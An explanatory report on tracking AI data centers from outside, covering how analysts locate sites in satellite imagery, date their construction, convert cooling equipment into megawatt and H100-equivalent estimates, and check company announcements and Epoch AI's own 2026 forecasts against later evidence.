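# Tracking AI data centers from outside: satellite imagery, power records and chip data

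## What outside observers measure and why

AI data centers house the computers that companies use to develop and run artificial intelligence. Epoch AI, a nonprofit research institute that keeps an open database of them, counts a group of buildings as one data center if they are close together (as a rule of thumb, less than about 10 km apart), share a hardware owner or operator, and run hardware specialized for AI. Companies disclose only some facts about these sites, so outsiders who want to know how much AI computing power exists, where it is and who controls it have to make estimates from satellite images, building and air-quality permits, utility records, company filings and chip sales.

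The key hardware is the AI chip, a processor built for AI work, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or a Huawei Ascend. Companies use these chips for training, which produces a model by adjusting it as it processes huge amounts of data, and for inference, which runs the trained model for customers or for the developer's own research. Both consist of arithmetic, measured in FLOP. One FLOP is one operation on floating-point numbers, the format computers use to store numbers with a fractional part. Ostrovsky (2026), in *What you need to know about AI energy use*, estimates that training a recent frontier model takes around 10^26 FLOP and a single chatbot reply takes around 10^14.

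### Why AI leaves a physical trace

A chip turns nearly all the electricity it draws into heat, because it does no mechanical work and stores almost no energy. Chips that work on the same model have to exchange data rapidly, so operators pack them close together, which concentrates the heat. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, one standard Nvidia rack holds 72 GPUs, stands a little over two meters tall on about half a square meter of floor, and draws more than 100 kilowatts. A rack in a data center without AI commonly draws about 10 kilowatts.

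Air cannot carry heat away from such a rack fast enough, so a liquid coolant flows through metal plates mounted on the chips and passes the heat to a water circuit, which carries it out of the computer rooms. Large outdoor machines then release the heat into the atmosphere. The two common types look different from above. An air-cooled chiller is a box-shaped unit with many small fans on top, while a cooling tower has a few large fans and releases heat by evaporating water. In a satellite image with pixels of 30 cm or less, an analyst can count the units and often the fans on each.

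The power supply is visible too. Nearly every large site has a substation, where electricity arrives from the grid, and rows of diesel backup generators. Some also have gas turbines that make electricity at or beside the site for its own use, which the industry calls behind-the-meter power. Warehouses and factories can resemble data centers from above, but the combination of cooling equipment, backup generators and a substation distinguishes data centers, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*.

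Some data centers are harder to spot. Amazon's standard data center has no obvious external cooling fans, yet it can house tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less viable as chips get hotter. Small data centers may also occupy existing buildings in cities. The common claim that AI infrastructure is hard to hide is therefore convincing for a gigawatt campus on open land but much less so for a site under 100 megawatts. Many such small sites could together provide a lot of computing power.

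### Megawatts and H100-equivalents

Observers usually describe a data center's size in megawatts (MW), or millions of watts. For scale, the city of San Diego draws about 800 MW on average, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*. A figure in megawatts is hard to interpret without knowing which equipment it covers.

IT power is the electrical power available to the servers and network. Facility power also includes the power used for cooling, power conversion and lighting. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is facility power capacity divided by IT power capacity. Engineers more often quote ordinary PUE, which is facility energy use divided by IT energy use over a period such as a year. Peak PUE tends to be somewhat higher because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Unless it has evidence about a particular site, Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of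 1.2 for hyperscalers (giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon) and 1.4 for everyone else.

GPUs use only part of the power that goes to IT equipment. Epoch AI has calculated typical overheads for Nvidia's GB200 systems. A server draws 1.53 times as much power as its GPUs alone, and all the IT equipment together draws 1.14 times as much as the servers. With a peak PUE of 1.4, the whole facility therefore draws 2.44 times as much as its GPUs. Of every 100 MW that such a facility can draw, about 71 MW go to IT equipment, including 63 MW to servers, of which the GPUs use 41 MW.

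Companies do not always say which of these quantities they are quoting, and mixing them up produces large errors. A cluster with 210 MW of server power has about 239 MW of IT power and, at a peak PUE of 1.4, about 335 MW of facility power. These figures are all capacities, and actual consumption at the sites in Epoch AI's database averages 60–80% of capacity because of idle time and maintenance.

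Power alone does not settle how much computing a site can do, since some chips do far more per watt than others. For that, Epoch AI uses the H100-equivalent (H100e): the number of Nvidia H100 chips with the same peak 8-bit performance. One H100 can in theory perform 1.979 × 10^15 such operations per second, so

H100e = (number of chips × peak 8-bit operations per second per chip) / (1.979 × 10^15).

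Eight-bit numbers are a low-precision format that takes little memory. Epoch AI chose them because, as far as it knows, most frontier training runs now use them. Inference often uses other formats, and no real workload reaches the theoretical peak, so H100e is a poor guide to how fast a site would finish a particular job, though it is a fair way to compare the size of two sites.

Computing capacity per megawatt varies widely between sites. In November 2026 Amazon's site at New Carlisle, Indiana, had the most IT power of any in the database, at 1,037 MW, but only 818,000 H100e, or roughly 790 per megawatt. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* estimates 170 MW and 81,000 H100e, or under 480 per megawatt, for a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia that runs Ascend chips. SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) Colossus 2 in Memphis, Tennessee, has about 1,175 H100e per megawatt.

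### The chain of inference

Observers need several steps to get from a photograph of a roof to a conclusion about AI, and they can see only the early ones directly.

| Link | What observers work from | Observed or inferred |
|---|---|---|
| Land and buildings | Satellite images, property records, permits | Observed |
| Facility power | Substations, turbines, generators, permits, utility statements | Equipment observed; megawatts inferred unless a document gives them |
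| IT power | Cooling equipment, facility power and peak PUE, or a chip count | Inferred |
| Number and type of chips | Company disclosures, or IT power plus estimates of who owns which chips | Usually inferred |
| Computing capacity | Chip count and the manufacturer's data sheet | Calculated |
| Use | Rental deals, press reports, company filings | Partly disclosed, often secret |
| Models produced | Statements by the developer | Disclosed by the developer or inferred |

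Analysts do not always follow this order. When a company reveals its chip count, Epoch AI estimates IT power from the chips, and it trusts that result more than an estimate based on cooling equipment.

Colossus 2 shows how the different kinds of evidence fit together. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2*, updated in August 2026, puts the site at 946 MW of IT power and about 1.1 million H100e. Satellite images show that land clearing began in February 2025. By that September, the site had 121 air-cooled chillers, enough to cool about 200 MW. The later figures rely on SpaceX's S-1, the filing a company submits to US regulators before selling shares to the public. SpaceX described a first cluster of about 110,000 processors with 210 MW of "compute power", a second of the same size with 220 MW, and an expansion of at least 220,000 processors with over 400 MW.

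Epoch AI takes "compute power" to mean server power. The three amounts sum to 830 MW, and multiplying by 1.14 to account for other IT equipment brings the total to 946 MW. The roughly 440,000 processors, each worth about two and a half H100s, give the 1.1 million. The headline figure for the best-known site in the field therefore comes from the company's own disclosure, and imagery serves as a check. The two agree reasonably well. The visible cooling equipment could support about 850 MW of IT power and the power equipment about 900 MW, both a little under the estimate.

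Sites of this size are very new. Epoch AI finds that the largest data center in August 2024 had the computing power of about 80,000 H100 chips, and that the record has since doubled every seven months.

In late 2024, Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argued that the number of chips, their type and their power consumption are all difficult to determine from satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* acknowledges that satellite images cannot show GPUs, but argues that they can still verify construction and support broad estimates of capacity. Heim and Pilz's objection about power has since weakened, because Epoch AI now believes that 80% of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. They still have a point about chips, since the number and type come from disclosures or estimates of chip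 ownership, and images only help estimate the power capacity, which limits how many chips a site could hold.

### Who does the tracking, and for whom

Epoch AI publishes the main open database of AI data centers, which anyone may download and reuse with credit. Its earlier list of more than 500 computing clusters relied mostly on company disclosures and media reports. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) warned that a machine's location does not necessarily determine who uses it, since many customers rent access remotely. The newer database adds imagery and permits. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025) announced it with 13 US sites, which held about 15% of the world's AI computing capacity at the time. By December 2026 the estimated coverage was 46%, with a 90% confidence interval from 30% to 79%.

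That interval shows that nobody knows the total very well. The estimate is also easy to misreport. Jacobs, in *A new map reveals the true scale of America's AI data center*, described the original 15% as the share missing from the database, when it was the share the database covered. In the same article, Jean-Stanislas Denain, a researcher at Epoch AI, explained the project's purpose by saying that insiders have plenty of proprietary data, while many others in the debate about AI's future do not.

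Paying customers have more options. The research firm SemiAnalysis sells a model that tracks more than 5,000 facilities, a much broader set than Epoch AI's because it covers cloud and rented data centers generally. SemiAnalysis' *Datacenter Industry Model* lists its buyers as hyperscalers, chip and equipment vendors, and investors, who want to know which competitors are adding capacity, where equipment will be needed and which projects are late. The firm also claims to divide OpenAI's and Anthropic's megawatts into training and inference, building by building. If accurate, this goes well beyond any public source, but the model is private and outsiders cannot check it. SatVu, a satellite company, offers investors heat images as independent verification that a site has started operating, but its *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* is sales material and therefore weak evidence.

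Journalists often get their material from specialist trackers. Cleanview, a commercial tracker, says that it used records to link Amazon to a planned 7.65-gigawatt gas power plant in West Texas, that *The New York Times* reported the link a day later, and that Amazon then confirmed it. Cleanview also checked satellite images of a project by the developer Fermi America. Fermi America's website described the first stage of construction as complete, but the images showed that no data center building had begun to rise.

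People who live near the sites care more about air, water and electricity bills than about H100e, so facility power and generators matter most to them. In Memphis, xAI had permits for 15 temporary gas turbines at its first Colossus site. By April 2025, photographs from a commissioned flight had shown 35, and after public complaints the company began to remove the extra ones. In *Behind the Story*, Beiser interviewed the journalist Pablo Jiménez Arandia, who found that residents in Chile had become experts on the industry by reading the hundreds or thousands of pages that a single project generates. *Who's Building That Data Center?* (Bartz, 2026) describes a public map for American towns in a similar position, called Powered By Who, which marks projects as proposed, contested, under construction or operational.

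Governments can use the same data to plan electricity grids or judge a rival country's progress. The Federation of American Scientists, a US research organization, says satellite images could also help verify future international agreements on AI. Its report is a useful guide to the methods but not a fully independent endorsement of them, because its author had worked on Epoch AI's database.

### Capacity, use and capability

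Most of this work tries to measure how much computing capacity exists. How the owners use that capacity and how much capability they get from each unit of it are separate questions.

A rough calculation for Colossus 2 shows how far a site's capacity can exceed what one model needs. At its theoretical peak of 2.20 × 10^21 operations per second, the site would complete the 10^26 FLOP of a recent frontier training run in under 13 hours. A real run would take considerably longer because chips never sustain their peak, but a site this large can clearly do much more than train one model. Epoch AI names three users of the site, SpaceXAI, Anthropic and Cursor, which makes an AI tool for programmers. A developer's own share is split between serving customers and research, and most of the research computing does not end up in a released model. Ostrovsky reports that final training runs accounted for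 less than a quarter of research and development spending on computing at OpenAI and at two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. The rest went to experiments, abandoned work and unreleased models. Chips serving customers look much like chips running experiments when a site is viewed from above.

Capability per unit of computing depends heavily on algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little computation a method needs to reach a given level of performance. As methods improve, the same chips can produce a better model, or an equally good one with less computation. A developer can adopt a better method without new land, permits or chillers, so satellite images of the site would show the same buildings and fans as before.

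## Finding a data center and dating its construction

Finding a data center usually starts with written sources. Epoch AI gets leads from company announcements, news reports, social media posts, other databases and its own older list of computing clusters. That list already included the Abilene, Texas, site of Stargate, OpenAI's program of very large data centers. Searching for one site can also reveal others. While looking for parts of Meta's Prometheus data center in a business park in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI's researchers found Amazon and Microsoft sites they hadn't known about.

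A lead often gives only a city or county, so the next step is to search free images of the area for freshly cleared land. Google Earth's images are sharp but may be old. More recent images are available from Sentinel-2, a European satellite program, at a lower resolution. Each pixel is ten meters wide, so a building 200 meters long is only 20 pixels long in the image. These images can show bare soil or a new roof but not a cooling unit. Low-resolution images come out about every three days, according to Epoch AI.

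Analysts confirm a candidate site with commercial satellite images. The Federation of American Scientists recommends a resolution of at least 50 cm per pixel to identify the equipment around a data center, and sharper images to count chiller fans. Epoch AI buys existing images from vendors such as Vantor and Airbus, and can also commission new ones.

If the images turn up nothing, Epoch AI searches text again, using AI tools to look for a more exact address in documents such as permits. Reporters also search records. *Microsoft's newest AI superfactory opens at sprawling Fayetteville campus* (The Atlanta Journal-Constitution, 2025) reports that a Microsoft spokesperson confirmed the company's new data center was in Fayetteville, Georgia, but declined to say where. The newspaper filed an open records request and found only one suitable site in the records.

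Epoch AI followed the whole sequence to find an Amazon site in Mississippi. The researchers first learned of Amazon data centers in the state from *The New York Times*, and they read that some were in Madison County. They looked over a large part of the county in Google Earth and noticed a big patch of freshly cleared land. When they zoomed in, they saw buildings that could have been data centers. The buildings matched an Amazon data center that they had already identified in Indiana.

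Amazon's standard buildings have no visible fans, so without the comparison an analyst might have mistaken them for warehouses. The method therefore works best on companies that reuse the same building design.

The researchers also knew the owner and the county before they looked at any images. The Federation of American Scientists doubts that analysts can find data centers from scratch with ordinary satellite images, because the buildings may look too generic. It considers automated detection mostly conceptual so far. The Mississippi case doesn't contradict that view, because a newspaper had already done the hardest part of the search.

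### Telling a data center from a warehouse

A data center's main building has a flat or gently sloping roof, often white, and so do many warehouses. If the only things around its edges are trucks and loading areas, the building is probably a warehouse. The equipment that gives a data center away looks like this from above:

- **Cooling units.** These are rectangular units, usually around the building or on its roof. In some images their fans look like dark holes.
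- **Backup generators.** These are smaller, thinner rectangles in a regular row beside the building. They have no fans on top, which helps to tell them from chillers, and their exhaust stacks are sometimes visible.
- **A substation.** In the United States this is usually an open gray lot with transformers (large boxes that change the voltage), steel frames and cables.

Substations look different outside the United States. In hot, dry places such as the United Arab Emirates, operators may put them indoors to control the temperature. In China, a rectangular building often covers the substation, and the cables coming out of it are the main clue. Someone used to American sites could easily conclude that such a site has no substation.

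Each of the three signs can mislead on its own. Water-cooled chillers are usually indoors, so a site may have more cooling equipment than is visible. A substation next to a data center may belong to a neighboring factory. Some sites draw power from a plant many miles away and have no large generators except backup units. A close match with a building that analysts have already confirmed can make up for a missing sign.

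### Reading the stages of construction

Images are better at showing change than at identifying a finished building. The Federation of American Scientists lists eight stages that an analyst can follow:

1. Site clearing
2. Data hall planning
3. Foundation work
4. Steel framing
5. Roofing
6. Cladding (the outer walls)
7. Installation of ventilation, cooling and substations
8. Commissioning, when engineers test the equipment before the building enters service

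On a large campus, the stages overlap because each building has its own schedule. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Shackelford* follows a second Stargate site in Texas, 20 km from Abilene. Land clearing began in August 2025. By January 18, 2026, the layout of five buildings was visible and steel framing had just started on the first. By April 14, steel framing was under way on three buildings and the first was getting its roof.

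The Federation of American Scientists suggests that a data center's foundations may show how many rows of racks a hall will hold. The roof later hides the foundations from above, so an old image from the right month can be more useful than a new one.

The last stages are the hardest to date, because the work moves indoors. Epoch AI assumes by default that a building starts operating 150 days after its roof is complete. If the cooling or power equipment is still missing by then, Epoch waits for evidence of both before treating the building as operating. The word "operational" adds to the confusion, because some companies use it to mean that the site is drawing power and others use it to mean that a cluster of chips is online.

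The rule worked reasonably well for the first buildings at Amazon's New Carlisle site in Indiana, which Anthropic uses. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* dates the start of operations in Buildings 1–7 to June 2025, because all their roofs had been complete for more than five months. In October, the head of Amazon's cloud business said that about 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana, which is consistent with seven buildings operating. His statement supports the number of buildings more than the date, since the chips could have started running at any time before he spoke.

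At Abilene, Epoch AI also used parked vehicles to judge which buildings were operational. In September 2025, cars stood in neat rows beside Building 1, while Building 2 still had trucks and construction equipment around it, so Epoch AI counted only Building 1. Buildings 3 and 4 looked complete on March 24, 2026, and Epoch AI had expected them to be running by April 1. But on April 22, Oracle, which owns the chips, posted that 200 MW was operational, which covers only the first two buildings. Epoch AI's *Changelog* records the revised date for Buildings 3 and 4 as late May. The images accurately showed the outside of the buildings but couldn't show how many racks workers had installed.

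Cost limits how often anyone can check a site. Commercial imagery ranges from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometer, and a single recent, sharp image can cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars. Users of free images can't choose the date or resolution, and the newest one may still show a field where builders have already laid foundations. Clouds and smoke can also hide a site, which is a serious problem in rainy regions.

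Even Epoch AI has few high-resolution images per site. Its page on New Carlisle lists five, and its *Microsoft Fairwater Atlanta*, which covers the Fayetteville site, lists three. For the months between these images, the researchers rely on Sentinel-2 imagery, documents and rules of thumb.

### Checking announcements at Ajman

The Federation of American Scientists used dated images to check Khazna Data Centers' claims about a site in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. Khazna, a large builder of data centers in the Middle East, announced the project on October 15, 2024. It planned 20 data halls of 5 MW each, or 100 MW in total. Khazna said it had already broken ground and promised that the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025 and complete within 15 months.

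The claim about breaking ground was true. A Sentinel-2 image from the day before the announcement shows the outline of the site and a dark line of disturbed earth. A sharper image from November 16 shows that the line was the start of a paved road.

Khazna's next claim, in a press release on April 21, 2025, was much more doubtful. It said that the "steel structures" were complete, but an image from April 3 shows unfinished foundations and bare ground in the eastern part of the building. Because that image was taken 18 days before the press release, it doesn't quite rule out the claim on its own, but later images come much closer to doing so. On May 28 and June 10, the dark base layer of the foundations was visible, and what were probably concrete slabs were being laid on top of it. By August 22, the metal framework was only nearing completion, and part of the foundation at the eastern end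 was still exposed. The roof had progressed significantly by November 13.

The Federation of American Scientists acknowledges that Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". If Khazna meant the building's frame, the announcement came at least four months too early.

In the same April update, Khazna also pushed back the opening date, saying it would finish the "initial project phase" in December 2026, 26 months after the original announcement. The Federation of American Scientists gives 18 to 30 months as the usual time from concept to commissioning, which made the revised date believable but not the original. Anyone who knew this range could have predicted the delay without satellite images. The images were more useful for checking the claim about steel, which could not be tested against typical construction times.

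This one site can't show how often companies exaggerate, but loose wording isn't confined to the Gulf. DataCenterNews' *AWS's $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic's AI growth* (2025) reported that New Carlisle became "fully operational" in October 2025, but also that seven of the site's 30 planned buildings were running.

### How Epoch AI's forecasts turned out

Forecasts by outside observers also need checking. On November 4, 2025, Epoch AI named five US sites that it thought would likely reach 1 gigawatt (GW), or 1,000 MW, of facility power in 2026. It expected New Carlisle to reach that level in January, Colossus 2 in February, Fayetteville in March (as a borderline case), Prometheus in May and Abilene in July.

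Epoch AI's directory now gives dated IT power figures for each site, which must be converted to facility power to compare them with the forecast. Epoch AI's default peak PUE is 1.2 for hyperscalers' sites and 1.4 for others, so a site reaches 1 GW of facility power at about 833 MW of IT power if it belongs to a hyperscaler and about 714 MW if it doesn't. For Abilene, Epoch AI settled on 147 MW of facility power and 103 MW of IT power per building. The facility figures in the table below are approximate and come from these ratios.

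| Site | Forecast for 1 GW of facility power | Dated IT power | Approximate facility power | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Carlisle | January 2026 | 626 MW (Dec 23, 2025); 910 MW (Mar 23, 2026) | 750 MW; 1,090 MW | Reached by March 23 |
| Colossus 2 | February 2026 | 490 MW (Apr 6); 946 MW (Jun 15) | 690 MW; 1,320 MW | Reached by June 15 |
| Fayetteville | March 2026 | 321 MW (May 15); 636 MW (Jun 14) | 390 MW; 760 MW | Not reached, and no further growth projected |
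| Prometheus | May 2026 | 471 MW (Aug 31); 676 MW (Nov 30) | 570 MW; 810 MW | Not reached; projected for 2027 |
| Abilene | July 2026 | 618 MW (Sep 10); 824 MW (Nov 1) | 880 MW; 1,180 MW | Reached around November 1, by estimate |

Three of the five sites reached 1 GW of facility power in 2026, all of them late. New Carlisle was up to two months late and Abilene about four. Colossus 2, whose power capacity has been disputed, was between one and four months late. The delay can't be dated more precisely because Epoch AI has no figure between April 6 and June 15.

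The results look worse if a reader mistakes the forecast for one about IT power. New Carlisle passed 1 GW of IT power only in October. Epoch AI listed Colossus 2 at 946 MW in its November 6 ranking update and at 1,246 MW by the end of the month, making it the largest site in the database. The other three remain well below 1 GW of IT power.

The choice of peak PUE has little effect on the two misses. With a PUE of 1.4 instead of 1.2, Fayetteville would have about 890 MW of facility power and Prometheus about 950 MW. Two more buildings are under construction on the Fayetteville campus, but Epoch AI doesn't know whether Microsoft will be the tenant.

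Prometheus missed partly because Meta had buildings ready before it had electricity for them. According to Epoch AI's *Meta Prometheus*, Meta houses many of its chips there in weatherproof tents. By August 31, 2026, twelve tents in the northern part of the site looked complete but still needed gas power plants. The site should pass 1 GW of facility power between January and July 2027, depending on the peak PUE.

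Part of the error in Epoch AI's forecast came from overestimating what already existed at Prometheus. In April 2026, it removed five data centers and a tent from its estimate for the site after an industry expert said that the tent wasn't for AI and that the five data centers weren't the ones Meta had refitted with H100 chips. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* cited 691 MW from Epoch AI's map in late 2025, but Epoch AI's current timeline lists only 76 MW of IT power in October 2025 and 368 MW in January 2026. The difference between IT and facility power is far too small to explain that gap.

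These results should be treated with caution because Epoch AI is in effect evaluating its own work. Some of the dates have outside support. The June figure for Colossus 2 matches SpaceX's filing, and the September figure for Abilene comes from an Oracle earnings call, where an executive said that six of the eight buildings, with 618 MW, had gone to the customer. Other dates are extrapolations, such as New Carlisle's October increase, which is dated more than four months after the last high-resolution image Epoch AI lists for the site.

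The November date for Abilene is the weakest. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* bases it on Building 8, which looked in March 2026 roughly as Building 3 had looked the previous September. It assumes that Building 3 started operating seven months after that September, and adds seven months to March. But the page now dates Building 3's start to late May, eight months after September, which would put Building 8's start in late November by the same reasoning. Oracle has given no date for Building 8.

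Other forecasts from November 2025 had mixed results. Epoch AI expected Colossus 2 to reach 1.4 million H100e in 2026, and the directory listed it at 1.475 million by the end of November. Epoch AI also expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be fully operational by September 2027, but its *Microsoft Fairwater Wisconsin* now projects the second quarter of 2028.

All the date errors were in the same direction, so such dates are best treated as the early end of a range. The time from land clearing to 1 GW of facility power is a useful check. By the dates above, it was under 16 months at Colossus 2 (xAI had projected 12), about 25 at New Carlisle and about 29 at Abilene. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Milam* gives a median of 2 to 2.5 years for the examples so far and uses it to project that another Texas site will be completed at the end of 2028.

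### How common are delays?

In mid-April 2026, a *Financial Times* article by Rafe Rosner-Uddin and colleagues gave a much broader estimate, using data from SynMax, which analyzes satellite images with AI. Almost 40% of the US data center projects due in 2026 were at risk of finishing more than three months late, according to the summary in Delfineo (2026). SynMax also estimated that builders had not yet started on more than 60% of the projects due in 2027. The article attributed the delays to shortages of electricians, pipefitters, gas turbines and transformers, along with strained grids, slow permits and local opposition. The companies denied that they were behind schedule, according to Tom's Hardware's *Analytics group signals possible delays at 40% of AI data center construction*.

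The figure is a forecast, made in April, of the share of projects due in 2026 that are at risk. PYMNTS's *Permitting Hurdles and Labor Shortages Threaten AI Data Center Timelines* left out the 2026 limit and applied the figure to US data center projects in general. The share of projects can also differ from the share of megawatts, because one late campus can have more capacity than many small buildings that open on time.

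Epoch AI's March 23 image supports one detail in the *Financial Times* article, that OpenAI's site in Milam County, Texas, had a single building under construction. It shows steel framing and roofing on just one building. The two sources agree less on Abilene. The article treated that site as on track, but within a week Oracle's post had led Epoch AI to push back its dates for it, though a project can be late by an outsider's schedule and still meet its owner's.

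In June 2026, SemiAnalysis disputed a related claim, that half of the year's planned US capacity would be delayed or canceled, in *Stop Saying Half of 2026 US Datacenter Capacity Is Canceled* (Knuhtsen, Barkin and Eliahou Ontiveros, 2026). The claim came from Bloomberg and the data firm Sightline Climate, not from SynMax. SemiAnalysis argues that Sightline counted announced projects that never had a realistic chance of opening in 2026. For example, one developer announced a 5 GW campus called Data City and said that 300 MW would open that year, but satellite images show no progress. SemiAnalysis's own forecast for North American capacity at the end of 2026 had changed in six months by only about 1% for sites that hyperscalers build themselves and by less than 5% for rented facilities.

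SemiAnalysis makes a good objection, and it applies to SynMax's figure too. The share of late projects depends on which announcements an analyst includes and whether the announced dates were ever plausible. A forecaster who had discounted those dates from the start would have little to revise when the projects slipped. But a forecast that stays the same isn't necessarily right, and SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in discrediting rival estimates because it sells its own.

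Knuhtsen and colleagues agree that some delays are real, and they use images to date them. The developer of a New Jersey site for the cloud company Nebius promised 100 MW by the end of 2025. In September an executive said he was about to deliver the first 50 MW building in full. An image from December 15 shows workers still installing the chillers for the second half of that building, so only about 25 MW was running.

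None of the five sites in Epoch AI's forecasts reached 1 GW of facility power in the month Epoch AI had given. Unrealistic announcements can't explain these delays, because all five sites were well into construction in November 2025.

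## Estimating power from cooling equipment

Once analysts know where a data center is and which buildings are finished, they can use its cooling equipment to estimate how much power it can use. The equipment has to remove heat as fast as the chips produce it. Operators avoid installing too little cooling, because they couldn't run all their chips at full power, or far too much, because it would waste money. Cooling capacity is therefore a reasonable guide to the power of the computers inside.

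Epoch AI has built a model that estimates a data center's power in megawatts from the cooling equipment visible in images. It has published the formulas and some of the model's errors, so outsiders can check how well the method works.

### From fans to megawatts

An analyst using the model works through these steps:

1. Identify the type of cooling equipment, such as air-cooled chillers or cooling towers.
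2. Count the units, and count the fans on each unit.
3. Measure the features that indicate a unit's size, such as the diameter of its fans and the floor space it takes up.
4. Estimate the cooling capacity of one unit from these features.
5. Multiply by the number of units and convert the total into IT power and facility power.

The fourth step uses a regression, a formula fitted to known examples. Epoch AI collected the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that a product's visible features predict its cooling capacity well. The formula for air-cooled chillers uses the number of fans, which is 24 on each chiller at Abilene. Cooling towers work differently, so they have a separate formula.

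Air-cooled chillers and cooling towers differ greatly in capacity. In September 2025, Eliahou Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou (2025), in *xAI's Colossus 2*, estimated that 119 air-cooled chillers at the Memphis site could provide roughly 200 MW of cooling, or about 1.7 MW each. A large cooling tower with two fans can provide about 30 MW. Mistaking one type for the other can therefore produce an absurd estimate, while miscounting the chillers by five would hardly change it.

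The last step uses two formulas:

IT power = (capacity per cooling unit × number of units) / cooling overhead

Facility power = IT power × peak PUE

Cooling equipment has to remove somewhat more heat than the IT equipment produces, because power supplies and lighting also warm the building. The cooling overhead accounts for this extra heat. The cooling capacity is still lower than the facility's total power, which includes the electricity that runs the cooling equipment. The overhead must therefore be between 1 and the peak PUE.

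Epoch AI's default values for peak PUE, 1.2 for hyperscalers and 1.4 for everyone else, are based on several published figures. Google reported an average PUE of 1.09 across its data centers in 2025. SemiAnalysis used 1.35 for a typical rented data center with Nvidia chips, and the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average of 1.44 for data centers of at least 30 MW. The default of 1.4 looks slightly low next to Uptime's average, since peak PUE should be higher than average PUE. But new AI sites may be more efficient than the ones Uptime surveyed, and an error of a few percent in PUE matters much less than an error in the cooling capacity. Epoch AI changes the default when it has evidence about a site. For example, air-cooled sites tend to have a higher peak PUE than sites with evaporative cooling, because air cooling is less efficient.

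### A worked example in Omaha

Epoch AI's published example is a building at Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska. A satellite image shows seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model uses these numbers to estimate a total cooling capacity of 210.5 MW.

Epoch AI was able to check this result against a permit document, which lists the towers' nominal capacity as 144,480 gallons of water per minute. To convert a flow of water into an amount of heat, the industry counts 3 gallons per minute as one "cooling tower ton", which stands for 15,000 BTU per hour, or 4,396 watts. (A BTU is the heat needed to warm one pound of water by one degree Fahrenheit.) The calculation is

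144,480 / 3 = 48,160 tons

48,160 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW

The model's estimate is within 1% of this value, which is very good for a method that starts from fan width. However, the permit value is itself uncertain, because the industry conversion assumes that the water cools by 10°F (5.6°C). This is the drop in temperature when 3 gallons per minute, or about 1,500 pounds of water per hour, loses 15,000 BTU per hour. The towers would release half as much heat at the same flow if Google ran them so that the water cooled by only 5°F.

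Dividing the cooling capacity by an illustrative cooling overhead of 1.1 would give 210.5 / 1.1 ≈ 191 MW of IT power. Google is a hyperscaler, so the default peak PUE is 1.2, and facility power would be 191 × 1.2 ≈ 230 MW. The choice of overhead doesn't matter much, because it has to be between 1 and 1.2, which puts IT power between about 175 and 210 MW.

Epoch AI's own estimate for the site is much lower. Its *Google Omaha*, updated in September 2026, lists 79 MW of IT power for each building and 237 MW for the three that Epoch AI considers operational. Three of the seven towers would be enough to cool 79 MW. Google may have installed spare towers so it can repair some while the others run, or it may run all of them well below their nominal capacity.

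Anyone who applied the two formulas mechanically to this building would get more than twice Epoch AI's figure. The Omaha example shows that the model can estimate the capacity of cooling towers very accurately, but the permit doesn't confirm the rest of the calculation. An analyst still has to judge how much of that capacity the servers need.

### How large the errors are

Product specifications suggest that a unit's true cooling capacity can be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate. The same unit removes different amounts of heat depending on its operating point, such as its fan speed. The Federation of American Scientists points out that an analyst can count cooling towers in an image but can't tell how fast their fans turn, so Epoch AI has to assume typical settings based on industry standards.

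Epoch AI reports that its actual errors have been much smaller. Its estimates were nearly perfect in the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity. In other cases, it compared the model's results with another reference value, such as an estimate of IT power based on the number of chips, and the results were between 77% and 118% of that value.

There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. The reference values in the second group are often estimates themselves, based on assumptions about how much power each server and its network equipment need. Epoch AI also acknowledges that the largest error was higher before it tuned the model using the reference data and theoretical considerations. A model usually fits the data used to tune it better than new data, so the range of 77% to 118% describes how well the tuned model fits known sites, and the errors at a new site could well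 be larger.

Epoch AI's more general figure allows for this to some extent. Epoch AI estimates that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For a site listed at 300 MW, that means a range of about 214 to 420 MW, and for one site in five the true value would be outside that range. Many of those estimates also draw on permits or company statements, so an estimate based on cooling equipment alone probably deserves a wider range.

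Errors at different sites may partly cancel out in the database's total, but only if they are independent. If Epoch AI has assumed the wrong fan speed for a common type of chiller, its estimates for every site with that chiller will be wrong in the same direction, and including more of those sites won't make the errors cancel out.

Estimates for a single site can span a wide range. The Federation of American Scientists reports that Epoch AI's calculations for the first Colossus data center in Memphis, which has both cooling towers and air-cooled chillers, ranged from roughly 200 to 500 MW. It describes this as in line with the published capacity of 300 MW, which is true, but the test is weak because a published figure of 220 or 480 MW would also have passed. Epoch AI's *Colossus 1* now lists 340 MW of IT power, based on company disclosures and regulatory filings as well as the cooling model.

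Combining sources in this way narrows the range, but estimates still differ by several hundred megawatts at Abilene, one of the best-documented sites in the world. Epoch AI had six estimates of facility power per building there, ranging from 139 to 190 MW. Some came from direct reports and others from its cooling and chip models. It chose 147 MW as the most trustworthy value, which gives about 1,180 MW for all eight buildings. The highest estimate would have given about 1,520 MW.

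### When the equipment is misleading or hidden

At Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, Epoch AI's researchers saw large fans and mistook the equipment for cooling towers. The cooling tower formula gave a power estimate of 1.5 GW, which they recognized as unrealistic for a building of that size. They later learned that the equipment was air-cooled condensers.

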